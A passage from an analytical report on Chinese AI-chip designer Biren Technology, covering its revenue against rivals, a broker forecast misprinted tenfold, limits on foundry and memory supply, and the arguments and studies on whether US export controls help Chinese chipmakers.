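| Iluvatar CoreX | 324.3 | 945.7 | 621.4 | 192% | +106.3 |

Biren's percentage growth was exceptional mostly because its starting revenue was low. Its growth rate was almost 14 times Moore Threads', but its revenue increase in yuan was only 14% larger. Biren's increase of RMB1,176.6 million would have been 168% growth from Moore Threads' starting revenue, or 363% from Iluvatar's.

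The ranking by growth also depends on the period, and Moore Threads grew faster than Biren from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026. Moore Threads had more revenue in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, so its revenue in the second half of 2025 must have been below RMB1,034 million. Its revenue therefore rose by at least 68% between the two half-years, while Biren's rose by 27%.

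#### Why Biren started so low

In the first half of 2025, Biren's revenue was far below that of its rivals. MetaX, another GPU designer, had revenue of RMB915 million, more than 15 times Biren's, according to The Standard. Moore Threads had 12 times Biren's revenue, and Iluvatar had more than five times.

Export controls on Nvidia cannot explain this gap, because all four companies competed with Nvidia under the same controls. The Entity List does not fully explain it either, because the US government added Moore Threads on the same day as Biren, and Moore Threads still sold far more.

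Biren's sales most likely trailed Moore Threads' because its product range did not yet include the BR166. They caught up in the half-year when that chip went into mass production. Irregular deliveries of large clusters probably made the gap look larger than it was.

Restrictions on Nvidia changed for every Chinese designer at the same time, but Cambricon's 4,300% revenue surge came a year before Biren's. A company's own products and supply evidently had a lot to do with when it could take advantage of the demand.

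Nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks shipped more accelerators in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, but two did not, despite Nvidia's decline.

#### What the rivals had in common

The comparison helps to isolate causes particular to Biren, but it cannot separate the effects of American controls, Chinese restrictions on Nvidia and the growing use of AI, which raised sales for every Chinese designer.

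IDC's unit counts suggest that the whole market grew by no more than 13% in a year, to 2.008 million chips in the first half of 2026. Shipments of non-GPU accelerators rose by about 80%, which implies about 564,000 in the first half of 2025. Nvidia alone shipped about 1.21 million GPUs in that earlier period, so the market was already at least 1.77 million chips.

Chinese companies' shipments grew much faster than that, so they came largely from replacing Nvidia's chips. This is good evidence for the substitution Blackwood described, but it does not show whether Washington or Beijing was responsible. The market might also have grown faster if Nvidia had been free to supply it.

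Huawei gained far more volume than Biren. Nvidia's shipments fell by about 533,000 chips, while Huawei's rose by about 265,000, equal to half of that drop. Biren's entire output for the half-year was 17,000 to 45,000 chips, equal to 3% to 8% of the drop.

Biren's managers said at a Goldman Sachs conference in May 2026 that Chinese cloud providers were willing to test new domestic GPUs because the supply of computing power could not keep up with demand for tokens, Southern Metropolis Daily reported. Tencent executives said in June that the company would bring in more Chinese chips in the second half of the year, for its own use and for customers. Neither statement shows how much of the shortage came from export controls.

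#### Profits and supply

Moore Threads' gross margin fell from 69.2% to 57.0% over the year, according to figures from Global Times and The Standard. Biren's fell by about the same amount, 12 percentage points, between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. The periods differ, but the similar falls suggest a shared cause, such as more expensive parts or stronger price competition. A change in Biren's own product mix is therefore a less likely explanation than it seemed from Biren's accounts alone.

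Even after the fall, Moore Threads' margin was 14 percentage points higher than Biren's, which is one reason Moore Threads nearly broke even while Biren made a large loss. Iluvatar reported a profit on lower revenue than either, but when the company forecast that profit in the summer, Lee noted that it came mainly from gains in the value of financial assets. Chip sales alone may not have made Iluvatar profitable.

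Differences in the companies' sales may also reflect how many chips each could get made. Sinolytics, a China consultancy, says the government coordinates access to scarce advanced manufacturing, with Huawei first, followed by companies such as Cambricon and Moore Threads. If so, sales partly reflect the government's priorities, and a company with lower sales does not necessarily have fewer willing customers.

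In *截至2026年6月30日止六個月中期業績公告* (2026), the Chinese edition of Biren Technology's half-year results, management said that the company's supply chain and assured capacity were becoming its core advantage over competitors. Rivals with higher revenue, such as Moore Threads, could make much the same claim.

### What investors expect

Biren's 2,000% revenue growth did not surprise investors for long. Its shares closed at HK$38.98 after the profit alert in August. On 25 September, four weeks after the full results and two weeks after the growth made headlines, they stood at HK$38.16, according to Google Finance's *Shanghai Biren Technology Co Ltd*. That was nearly double the listing price but 46% below the year's high of HK$70.75. At that price, the company was worth HK$98.9 billion, or about $12.7 billion.

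The forward price-to-sales ratio divides a company's market value by the revenue that brokers expect it to earn in the current year. Lee calculated a ratio of about 37 for Biren in August, close to Iluvatar's 35 but well below Moore Threads' 75 and MetaX's 90. He attributed the higher ratios to the scarcity of GPU companies on mainland Chinese stock exchanges. Biren and Iluvatar are listed in Hong Kong, where investors apparently valued each company's expected sales about equally, even though Biren's reported growth was ten times Iluvatar's.

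#### A forecast ten times too large

Blackwood wrote that analysts expected Biren's revenue to reach $4.09 billion in 2026, $13.39 billion in 2027 and $27.38 billion in 2028, but these figures are almost certainly ten times too large.

The growth rates printed beside them give the error away. Blackwood put growth for 2026 at 165%. Biren's revenue in 2025 was RMB1,034.6 million, so in millions of renminbi:

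1,034.6 × 2.65 = 2,742

That is about $0.41 billion, one-tenth of the printed figure. Applying the growth rates for the next two years, 228% and 104%, gives $1.34 billion and $2.73 billion, also one-tenth of the printed figures.

Biren's actual results rule out the larger number as well. To reach it, the company would need $3.9 billion in revenue in the second half, 21 times the $184 million it made in the first. Its price-to-sales ratio would also be about 3, far from the 37 Lee calculated.

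The mistake probably happened in translation. Chinese financial reports usually count money in units of 亿, or 100 million. A forecast of 27.5亿 yuan is RMB2.75 billion, but a translator who took 亿 to mean a billion would get RMB27.5 billion, or $4.09 billion. Blackwood did not name the broker. The article also says that Biren "initiated coverage" with an "Outperform" rating, which looks like another translation error because brokers publish those ratings.

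The forecasts for adjusted profit have the same problem. The corrected forecasts are a loss of $115 million in 2026 and profits of $173 million in 2027 and $568 million in 2028.

| Year | Printed by Blackwood | Corrected | Corrected, in RMB million | SWS Research, February 2026, in RMB million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $4.09 billion | $0.41 billion | 2,750 | 2,021 |
| 2027 | $13.39 billion | $1.34 billion | 9,000 | 3,951 |
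| 2028 | $27.38 billion | $2.74 billion | 18,400 | – |

The last column comes from SWS Research (2026), Shenwan Hongyuan's research arm. Its forecasts are similar in magnitude to the corrected ones for 2026, which is further evidence of the error.

#### How demanding the forecasts are

SWS Research's revenue forecast for 2026 now looks low. Biren earned 61% of it in the first half, so it could still meet the forecast if second-half revenue were 36% lower than first-half revenue. To reach the corrected optimistic forecast of RMB2,750 million, Biren needs about RMB1,515 million in the second half, 23% more than in the first. Its year-on-year growth would then drop from about 2,000% in the first half to 55% in the second.

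The broker also expected Biren to lose more in the second half than in the first, despite higher sales. Its corrected forecast for the whole year is an adjusted loss of about RMB770 million. Biren lost RMB337.2 million in the first half, which leaves more than RMB430 million for the second.

One of the two forecasts for 2027, RMB9,000 million, is more than twice the other, RMB3,951 million. SWS Research expected Biren to roughly break even, with an adjusted profit of RMB74 million, while the corrected forecast implies about RMB1,160 million. The unnamed broker had more recent results to work from. Both forecasts depend heavily on the BR20X.

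Morgan Stanley estimated in October that Chinese chips met 35% of China's needs in 2025 and would meet 45% in 2026, 68% in 2027 and 95% in 2030, Southern Metropolis Daily reported. The jump in 2027 depends on better supplies of advanced chips and memory. Other analysts made a similar forecast, which Tom's Hardware described in *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*.

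A larger Chinese share would not necessarily go to Biren. The analysts in the Tom's Hardware story expected Cambricon and Huawei to gain the most, and Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, named the same two companies as the likely leaders in AI servers. Even if Biren reached the corrected $2.74 billion in 2028, it would have only about 2% of the market, which would be worth about $142 billion by then if it followed CIC's path.

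The 2028 forecast is also the least certain, because Blackwood ties Biren's growth through that year to products beyond the BR20X. Biren plans to launch the BR30X, for data centres, and the BR31X, for smaller devices, in 2028. Both chips were still in feasibility studies and early research in April 2026, when the brokerage CMB International published *从比伦科技参观中汲取的启示* after visiting the company.

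## Manufacturing and memory supply

Biren probably had enough stock in mid-2026 to meet brokers' revenue forecasts for the rest of the year. The 2027 forecasts are much harder to meet because they depend on a new chip, a Chinese production line with uncertain yields, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that US rules keep out of China.

Better supply may also have contributed to the 2,000% growth.

### From wafer to server

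Chip designers lay out an accelerator with specialised software, most of which comes from American companies. Biren needs a licence to receive this software from them because it is on the Entity List.

The foundry then builds the circuits on a wafer, a silicon disc 300 mm across, by projecting patterns onto it layer by layer. TSMC made the BR100 on its 7-nanometre process, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Under US rules, TSMC now needs a licence to make chips for Biren, and China's own foundries cannot freely buy the best equipment.

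Chinese foundries cannot buy extreme-ultraviolet machines, which print very fine patterns in one exposure. They have to use older deep-ultraviolet machines and expose the finest layers several times. Each extra exposure takes time and adds a chance of misalignment, which can ruin a die. TSMC achieved good yields with repeated exposures in its first 7-nanometre process, but it had more experience and unrestricted access to tools.

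After the foundry tests the wafer and cuts it up, a packaging company joins the working dies to the HBM. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all of the world's HBM. In December 2024 the US extended its export controls to HBM, including HBM made in South Korea. Chinese chip designers have since had to rely on earlier stock, smuggled parts or what Chinese companies can make.

The BR100 also used TSMC's packaging technology, so Biren had to replace TSMC at this step too.

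Finally, server makers install the finished cards in servers. At the end of June 2026 they owed Biren Technology RMB36.6 million for "toll manufacturing", in which one company processes another's materials for a fee. Biren probably supplies the cards and records their value as money owed to it until the finished servers come back. The Entity List matters less at this step because server makers that are not on the list can buy their own processors and networking parts.

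### Who makes Biren's chips

A Biren representative told the 21st Century Business Herald on 25 November 2026 that the company buys chip manufacturing and packaging from suppliers in China. The representative also said that Biren had not bought any items covered by US export rules since 2023 and had replaced them with Chinese products or its own.

The second claim is surprisingly broad. For companies in Biren's category on the Entity List, US rules can cover chips made abroad with American tools, and Chinese foundries have many of these tools. Biren's foundry may have a production line without them, or Biren may interpret the rules differently from US officials. The statement did not name the foundry or explain why Biren's chips would fall outside the rules.

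Dolphin Research, a Chinese investment research firm, named SMIC and Hua Hong as the only Chinese foundries able to supply advanced chips, in an analysis republished as 虎嗅网's *壁仞科技港股上市首日飙涨82%，国产GPU赛道价值重估* (2026). It wrote that Biren had moved to Chinese production lines after losing access to TSMC and was preparing to use Hua Hong as part of a two-line plan. If so, SMIC probably made the chips Biren has sold since the move, but this is an inference.

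Biren may not have needed a new foundry for its earliest sales. It sold only 12,470 chips between 2023 and June 2025, which a few hundred wafers could have supplied. TSMC might have made some of those dies before Biren's Entity List designation cut off its access. If so, the jump in sales in late 2025 could be partly due to Chinese production becoming available in quantity.

Dolphin also reported that Hua Hong owns shares in Biren. The directors' statement about suppliers does not rule this out if the stake is 5% or less.

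Biren has two possible foundries, so its supply of advanced wafers is highly concentrated, however many other suppliers it has. Investors seemed to have this in mind on 25 November, when Biren's shares fell 24.71%. Sina Technology's *壁仞科技回应股价下挫* (2026) linked the fall to the new US export rules and to rumours that foundries outside China were tightening checks on orders for advanced chips. Other Chinese GPU companies' shares fell too. If Biren's statement is accurate, stricter checks abroad should hardly affect its current production, but investors evidently were not reassured in time.

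### China's output and Biren's place in the queue

Dolphin estimated China's supply of AI chips in 2026 at about 2.6 million and demand at 4.2 million. It expected the shortage to last until around 2028 or 2029, and wrote that any company able to ship in volume could win orders until then.

The supply estimate seems reasonable given IDC's shipment figures. Suppliers other than Nvidia shipped about 1.33 million accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, or 2.66 million at an annual rate. However, shipments are an imperfect measure of Chinese production, because some of these chips may contain dies that foreign foundries made earlier, and a few may have come from AMD.

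Neither figure measures how many 7-nanometre wafers SMIC can process or its yield, the share of dies that work. A foundry that doubles its yield gains as many working dies as one that doubles its number of wafers, without buying more machines. According to Dolphin, Hua Hong's 7-nanometre line was still increasing production in June, and its low yields were the main short-term limit on Biren's shipments.

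Biren needs very little of this capacity. It earned RMB26,000 to RMB35,000 per die in 2024 and early 2025, and at that rate its computing sales in the first half of 2026 represent about 33,000 to 45,000 dies. A wafer has room for about 100 dies half the size of the BR100. If 30% to 58% of the dies worked and 5% of packages failed, Biren would have used roughly 600 to 1,600 wafers in six months. Large foundry plants process tens of thousands of wafers a month.

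Biren's growth therefore depends less on China's total capacity than on how much priority Biren gets. Dolphin described a quota system that allocates advanced capacity for strategic reasons instead of selling it to the highest bidder. It thought the system favoured Biren, which has the support of the Shanghai government and a connection with Hua Hong. Sinolytics' ranking is less encouraging for Biren because it puts Huawei first.

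Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in the first half of 2026, about 43% of all non-Nvidia shipments. Shipping 5% more would require parts for another 28,600 chips, a number well within the range of estimates for Biren's entire output. If both companies use the same production lines, a small increase in Huawei's production could therefore leave Biren short of supply.

#### Memory

The supply of HBM is even harder to estimate. Companies that stockpiled foreign memory before the US restricted it have little reason to publish how much they have left, and smuggled memory does not appear in official statistics.

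A stockpile also becomes less useful with time, because stacks bought for the BR166 may be too slow for the BR20X.

China's main hope for a domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), which makes ordinary computer memory. SiliconANGLE reported in December 2025 that CXMT planned to start producing HBM by the end of 2026. Even on that schedule, CXMT could have contributed little to accelerators sold in 2026. Making HBM requires stacking thin memory dies and connecting them vertically. A fault in one layer can spoil the whole stack, so early production is likely to be small, with many defective stacks.

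A delay at CXMT could hold Biren back even if SMIC and Hua Hong solved all their problems with yield.

### How yield and memory limit output

Suppose a foundry processes 1,000 wafers for an accelerator like the BR166, with 100 dies on each wafer. Every accelerator needs two working dies and four stacks of HBM, and 5% of the assembled packages fail. The number of finished accelerators is then:

0.95 × the smaller of (working dies ÷ 2) and (HBM stacks ÷ 4)

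The table uses die yields of 58% and 30%, which correspond to 1 and 2.2 random flaws per 1,000 square millimetres of silicon. These yields are illustrative, not estimates for SMIC or Hua Hong.

| Die yield | HBM stacks available | Pairs of working dies | Sets of four stacks | Finished accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80,000 | 15,000 | 20,000 | 14,250 |
| 30% | 120,000 | 15,000 | 30,000 | 14,250 |
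| 58% | 80,000 | 29,000 | 20,000 | 19,000 |
| 58% | 120,000 | 29,000 | 30,000 | 27,550 |

At a 30% yield, another 40,000 stacks of memory would not increase output, because the company has no dies to attach them to. With 80,000 stacks, raising the yield from 30% to 58% nearly doubles the number of working dies but increases output by only a third, because above a 40% yield production is limited by memory rather than by the foundry's supply of working dies.

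Packaging failures are expensive because each one usually wastes two working dies and four memory stacks. If memory is the scarcest part, a chip designer may prefer a slower packaging company that breaks fewer stacks.

The example also helps with Biren's accounts. A company can have warehouses full of one part and still be unable to finish its products.

### Stock and advance payments

At the end of June 2026, Biren Technology held inventories of RMB1,214.8 million, up 28.1% since the end of 2025. It had also prepaid RMB1,534.0 million for inventories and services, an increase of 230.0%.

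| | End of 2025 | End of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inventories (RMB million) | 948.6 | 1,214.8 |
| Prepayments for inventories and services (RMB million) | 464.8 | 1,534.0 |
| Owed to suppliers (RMB million) | 135.2 | 329.3 |
| Inventories, in months of cost of sales | 13.0 | 10.3 |
| Prepayments, in months of cost of sales | 6.4 | 13.0 |

The last two rows compare each amount with the cost of goods sold in the preceding six months. Biren's inventory grew more slowly than its cost of goods sold, while its advance payments grew much faster.

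Ten months of stock is a lot for a company said to be short of chips. Some of it may be memory or dies waiting for other parts, systems that customers have received but not yet accepted, or materials for the BR20X. Biren's half-year results give only the total, so they do not show whether the stock is a healthy reserve or mismatched parts.

If Biren could sell all of that stock at its first-half gross margin of 42.7%, it would bring in about RMB2.1 billion. It needs only about RMB1.5 billion in the second half to meet the more optimistic forecast for 2026, so on paper it already had more than enough stock in June.

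The prepayments suggest that Biren expects to make far more chips and that its suppliers have more bargaining power than it does, since a buyer with several possible suppliers can usually pay after delivery. In its October placing notice, Biren said suppliers were increasingly asking customers to pay and reserve capacity in advance, and were taking longer to deliver. It also said that large customers, including internet companies, wanted proof that their suppliers had enough stock to complete big orders on time.

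These payments do not guarantee that Biren will receive the chips. A foundry may deliver late or produce fewer working dies than planned, and a government quota could still change. The total also does not show what Biren bought, since "inventories and services" could include wafers, memory, packaging and testing. Some suppliers may have asked for the full price upfront, while others took a small deposit.

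Biren's prepayments to suppliers are also poor evidence of demand, because they reflect what the company hopes to sell. By the end of June, its customers had paid it very little in advance.

Management wrote in August that Biren had "secured ample capacity" across the supply chain. Less than six weeks later, in its October notice, Biren described worsening shortages and asked investors for more money to reserve capacity. Both statements could be true if "ample" referred to Biren's earlier production plan, which it has since enlarged. But the company also had reason to sound secure when it reported results and to stress shortages when it sold shares.

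### Paying for the next generation

Biren allocated 60% of the proceeds from its July placing, or HK$4,222.5 million, to commercialising and producing its next-generation products. Biren argued that it needed "adequate capital to ramp up the production" to fill orders on time, according to The Next Web's *China’s Biren raises $892M to build GPUs that can take on Nvidia* (2026). It also cited larger supply-chain commitments in the near future, according to The Standard's *Biren Technology plans to raise nearly 707 billion through first placing*, whose headline overstates the HK$7.07 billion a hundredfold.

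The Next Web reported that Biren had spent more than 70% of the money from its January listing by the end of June, but Biren's results put the figure at 30.9%. The higher figure may include money Biren had committed but not yet paid.

Biren first expected to spend the HK$4,222.5 million by the end of 2027. By 30 September 2026 it had spent HK$814.8 million, about 19%. It then told investors that it would spend most or all of the remaining HK$3,407.7 million by around the end of 2026. That would mean spending about four times as much in the last quarter as it had since the placing closed in July.

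The October placing added to this budget. Biren set aside about 70% of the proceeds, or HK$2.8 billion, for buying parts, preparing production and commercialising the same generation of products.

The unspent July money and the October allocation together came to about HK$6.2 billion, or RMB5.4 billion. The higher forecast for 2027 revenue is RMB9 billion, and at the first-half gross margin, the goods sold would cost about RMB5.2 billion. Biren can therefore probably afford the parts to meet even that forecast, though some of the money will go to other launch costs. It is much less certain that its suppliers can deliver them.

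### Whether the BR20X has shipped

By early December 2026, Biren had reported sending the BR20X to customers for testing, but not a commercial launch or volume deliveries.

Biren Technology said in its annual report in March that it planned to launch the BR20X commercially in 2026, and in June Dolphin expected the launch in the fourth quarter. On 17 September the financial site 中金在线 reported that the Japanese brokerage Daiwa believed the chip was in final tuning, debugging and validation, after which cloud companies would test it.

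Biren's October notice suggests the chip was at an earlier stage of development than that. The company had powered it on, completed the first tests, and was beginning post-silicon validation. 东方财富网's *壁仞科技新一代产品BR20X成功点亮 客户送样及商业化量产在即* (2026) identified the chip as the BR20X. During post-silicon validation, engineers check real chips from the foundry for faults that simulations missed. They can work around many faults in software, but a serious one may require changes to the design and a new batch of wafers, which takes months.

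Biren expected to send samples to customers and begin volume production "over the coming quarters" if validation went well. It was already buying parts and reserving capacity instead of waiting for the results. This could save several months if the chip works, but a serious fault could leave Biren with wafers it cannot use.

On 26 November a Biren representative told Sina Technology that the BR20X was ahead of schedule, had matched Nvidia's H200 in tests and was with several customers. Customers' own tests will be better evidence of its speed, but they will show less about yield, because a foundry can produce a few hundred good samples with a process far too wasteful for volume production.

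Biren's revenue for the second half of 2026 will again come almost entirely from the BR10X series, unless the company began large deliveries of other products in the last weeks of the year.

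## Arguments and studies on whether export controls help Chinese chipmakers

Critics of US export controls argue that the rules have backfired by giving companies like Biren a protected home market. Supporters reply that Chinese chip designers can sell more even while China has far less computing power than it would without the controls. Both could be right, because one company's sales growth doesn't measure a country's total supply of chips.

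### The backfire argument

The best-known critic of the controls is Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who has a commercial interest. In May 2025 he guessed that China's market would be worth $50 billion the following year.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told journalists that Chinese researchers who cannot get enough Nvidia chips "will use their own", according to a transcript in Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure* (2025). He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95% to 50% in four years, and that the controls had given local companies "the spirit, the energy, and the government support" to develop faster. Fortune (2025) reported that by October he was saying the share had fallen to zero.

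Sales to those customers then help fund research. In July 2026 The Next Web applied this reasoning to Biren, calling the gap Nvidia had left "the whole opportunity" and describing it as worth almost $900 million in new capital. Biren has relied more on investors than on customers to fund its research, because its gross profit does not yet cover its research spending.

Huang also worries that developers will tune their models for Huawei's chips, which would give other users a reason to buy those chips. In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, released a model on Huawei's chips first, according to Ray Data Co's *dwarkesh jensen case for chips china transcript* (2026). Patel objected that Tesla's cars and Apple's iPhones had not locked in Chinese customers. Huang replied that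 computing is different, citing the long lives of x86 and ARM, two families of processors that programmers write for, in an exchange summarised in Ray Data Co's *Jensen Huang Fires Back on China Chip Ban* (2026).

The last step is competition abroad. Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'* reported that Huang said in May 2026 that Huawei was "flourishing in our absence" and exporting its technology. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reported that, in remarks prepared for two House committees on 1 December, he compared the situation to 5G mobile networks, where he thinks the United States gave up its lead.

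Huawei's sales fit this account. The company expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). Huang's market shares are less reliable. According to IDC, Nvidia still had 34% of Chinese shipments in the first half of 2026. Nvidia's revenue from Chinese customers also doubled in the fiscal year to January 2025, so its share could have fallen in those years without local companies taking any of its existing sales.

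### Protecting an infant industry

Huang's argument resembles an old case for protecting "infant industries". A new industry has high costs because it lacks experience, and it cannot gain it if established foreign companies win all the customers. A government may therefore keep foreign products out temporarily with tariffs or import bans.

If a producer's unit cost falls by 20% each time its cumulative output doubles, four doublings reduce the cost to 41% of the original (0.8⁴), which may be low enough for it to compete without help. If parts shortages limit the producer to two doublings, its unit cost falls only to 64% of the original.

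Economists commonly judge such protection by two tests, named after John Stuart Mill and Charles Bastable. Mill's test requires that the industry eventually be able to survive without protection. Bastable's also requires that the later gains exceed what buyers lose in the meantime.

For example, suppose protection costs buyers RMB10 billion a year for five years and then saves them RMB4 billion a year indefinitely. At a 5% interest rate, the savings are worth RMB63 billion today, which is more than the RMB43 billion in costs. At 10%, the savings are worth only RMB25 billion and no longer cover the costs, which are worth RMB38 billion.

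Even an industry that passes both tests may not need protection. If a company expects to keep the future profits itself, investors can cover its early losses. The case for government help is stronger when other companies benefit too, for example when trained engineers change jobs or a foundry improves its process for every customer. Biren's share sales suggest that it had little trouble raising private money, although the closed market may have helped attract investors.

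Protection works best when domestic companies still compete with each other and can expand. China has competition, with at least 11 suppliers of AI accelerators. It is more doubtful that they can expand, because US controls also restrict chipmaking tools and memory. A government that protects an infant industry normally lets it import the best machinery.

Huang's fear could come true even if the policy failed Bastable's test. Chinese buyers might never recover what they lost by using worse chips, and Nvidia would still face a new competitor.

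*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a game-theoretic model of this problem by Yoon and colleagues. In the model, very strict controls can speed up a rival's innovation, while very loose ones allow persistent evasion. The result shows that strict controls could backfire, but not that US controls are strict enough to do so.

### The case for the controls

Supporters of the controls care most about how much computing power China has. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, compared Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans. Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and McGuire expected the gap to reach 17 times by the second half of 2027. He attributed Huawei's slow progress mainly to controls on chipmaking equipment, which have kept SMIC at about 7 nanometres.

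David Feith, a former National Security Council official, made a similar case to the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026. In *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026), he argued that Chinese companies' complaints about shortages and efforts to smuggle chips were signs that the controls were working.

Feith also rejected the idea that controls caused China's drive for self-reliance. China came to dominate or succeed in solar power, batteries, electric vehicles and high-speed rail without comparable US controls. These examples show that Beijing does not need American restrictions to build an industry, though they do not rule out that restrictions made it move faster in chips.

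In 2017, five years before the October 2022 controls, Beijing published a national strategy to lead the world in AI by 2030, as King's College London's *Will China win the AI race?* notes. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argues that China would probably create demand for local chips whatever the United States sold, for example by keeping American chips out of critical infrastructure. China's restrictions on Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips support that prediction.

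McGuire read the H20 restrictions differently, calling them "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. But Beijing kept restricting the H200 for months after Washington approved it. Chinese officials may have been holding out for even better chips, but protecting local chipmakers is at least as plausible a motive.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, also opposes selling powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China. Anthropic's models compete with Chinese ones, so he too has a commercial interest.

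### How each side answers the other

Huang responds to the figures on computing power by saying that China has "all the chips they need". That is hard to reconcile with his claim that Nvidia is missing a huge market, or with the $2.4 billion of Hopper products it sold in China in the quarter to October 2026.

A better reply is that shortages force engineers to improve. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, describes how this could help Huawei. As Chinese developers run more of their work on its Ascend chips, they find faults and pass on what they learn, so Huawei can make better chips and software, which attract more developers. Epoch AI thinks this cycle is still at an early stage and Huawei's software is years behind CUDA. Biren's software could improve in the same way, but the company has far fewer chips in use to learn from.

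Other critics focus on long-term effects. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (2024), by Whitney, Schleich and Reinsch, warned that Chinese companies would redesign their products to avoid American parts and that US companies would lose revenue that funds research, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) says export controls have rarely stopped a technology from spreading in the long run. Supporters of the controls can accept that and still value a delay of several years.

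Supporters also question whether more American sales would hold back China's chip industry. Feith argued that looser controls would "subsidize" it. This argument is convincing for chipmaking tools, which would let Chinese foundries make more and better chips, but less so for finished chips, because every H200 a Chinese company buys could replace a domestic one.

Biren would probably be worst off if Washington let Nvidia sell chips in China but kept its restrictions on chipmaking tools and memory, which is roughly what it did with the H200.

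### Studies of companies affected by controls

The most detailed study of companies' responses is *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), by economists at the New York Fed, the Federal Reserve Board and the University of Massachusetts. They collected the names of 732 Chinese organisations on the Entity List and two similar US lists, then matched 92 of them to 358 American suppliers using a database that records when business relationships begin and end.

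For each round of listings, the economists compared American suppliers that had a listed Chinese customer with suppliers of similar size in the same industry that exported to China but had no listed customer. They followed both groups from three years before the listing to three years after and combined the results from all the rounds. The groups had similar trends before the listings, so it is more likely that the controls caused the later differences.

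The affected suppliers' share prices fell by an average of 2.5% relative to what market movements would predict, a loss of $857 million in market value per company and about $130 billion in total. Their revenue fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6%. Within three years, they had not found customers in the United States or allied countries to replace those they had lost. *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, a later paper on mutual funds, found that the suppliers' share prices later recovered, so the loss in market value may have been temporary.

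The Chinese results are closer to Biren's situation. After a listing, Chinese companies lost American suppliers but added new Chinese ones, and their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. Foreign companies that already supplied them also earned more revenue, especially those based in countries allied with the United States.

This is good evidence that listings lead Chinese companies to buy from one another. Biren's move from TSMC to Chinese suppliers fits that finding, though the data end in the third quarter of 2023, just before Biren's own listing. The database counts relationships but doesn't measure whether the new suppliers were as good or as cheap, so a company that replaced TSMC with a worse foundry would appear to have fully made up for the loss.

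The comparison may also understate the effect. Affected American suppliers ended 50% to 75% more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on the lists, so some of the Chinese companies in the comparison group had probably lost American suppliers too.

The method cannot separate the effect of the listing from the effect of any help Beijing gives a company because it was listed. It is also poorly suited to studying the rules on Nvidia's chips, which apply to all of China at once and leave no unaffected Chinese buyers for comparison. Those rules are the most likely to have brought Biren customers.

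Findings on innovation differ partly because the studies cover different countries. Crosignani and colleagues cite Han, Jiang and Mei (2024), who found that US controls had encouraged Chinese innovation that relied less on American technology. Schumacher, writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found no harm to innovation in a small sample of thirty firms. Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman (2024) used an economic model and concluded that broad semiconductor restrictions could leave the United States better off. Their conclusion depends on the model's assumptions about how technology passes between countries.

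### Comparisons of computing capacity

To compare countries' computing power, analysts usually convert different chips into a common unit. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak performance by that of Nvidia's H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. It estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia will make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s.

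| Analysis | What it compares | Chinese total as a share of the American one |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire, December 2025 | Huawei's and Nvidia's output in 2026 | Under 3%, or about 4% if Huawei makes far more chips than expected |
| Institute for Progress, cited by Feith | Huawei's and US output in 2026 | 0.9–2.3% |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Huawei's and Nvidia's output in 2026 | 3.8%, at most 6% |
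| Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, October 2026 | Computing power that has ended up in each country since 2022 | About 14% |

The last figure is higher because it includes imported chips and leaves out the Nvidia chips that go to other countries. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. That would put the total at about 2 million H100 equivalents, or 12% of the 17.1 million worldwide in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

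Epoch AI notes that these estimates exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Federal Reserve staff (2026) warned that data on Chinese computing systems should be treated as a minimum because China discloses so little.

Forecasts of Huawei's output have proved too low. McGuire assumed that it would make 400,000 AI chips in 2025 and treated 800,000 as a very aggressive case, but Epoch AI later put the actual number at 800,000. His conclusion holds because Nvidia's output is much larger. Huawei could nearly double its production in 2026 and still make less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

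Biren's sales in the first half of 2026 were equivalent to about 2,600 to 23,000 H100s, or 0.02% to 0.2% of Nvidia's estimated output over six months, so they hardly affect the totals. The range reflects uncertainty about how many chips Biren sold and how fast they are.

Comparing the two countries' output doesn't show how much of the gap the controls caused, because Nvidia was far ahead before 2022 and would presumably have stayed ahead. The evidence on memory is more specific. Chinese companies stockpiled over 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the US restricted it, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI names Biren among the companies competing for that memory and assumes that Huawei will get 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026.

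Huawei's position looks much stronger inside China, where it has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of new AI computing power, at least on paper, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Critics of export controls can cite this as proof of a protected market, while supporters can point out that the market Huawei leads has too few chips.

### What Chinese AI developers have had to do

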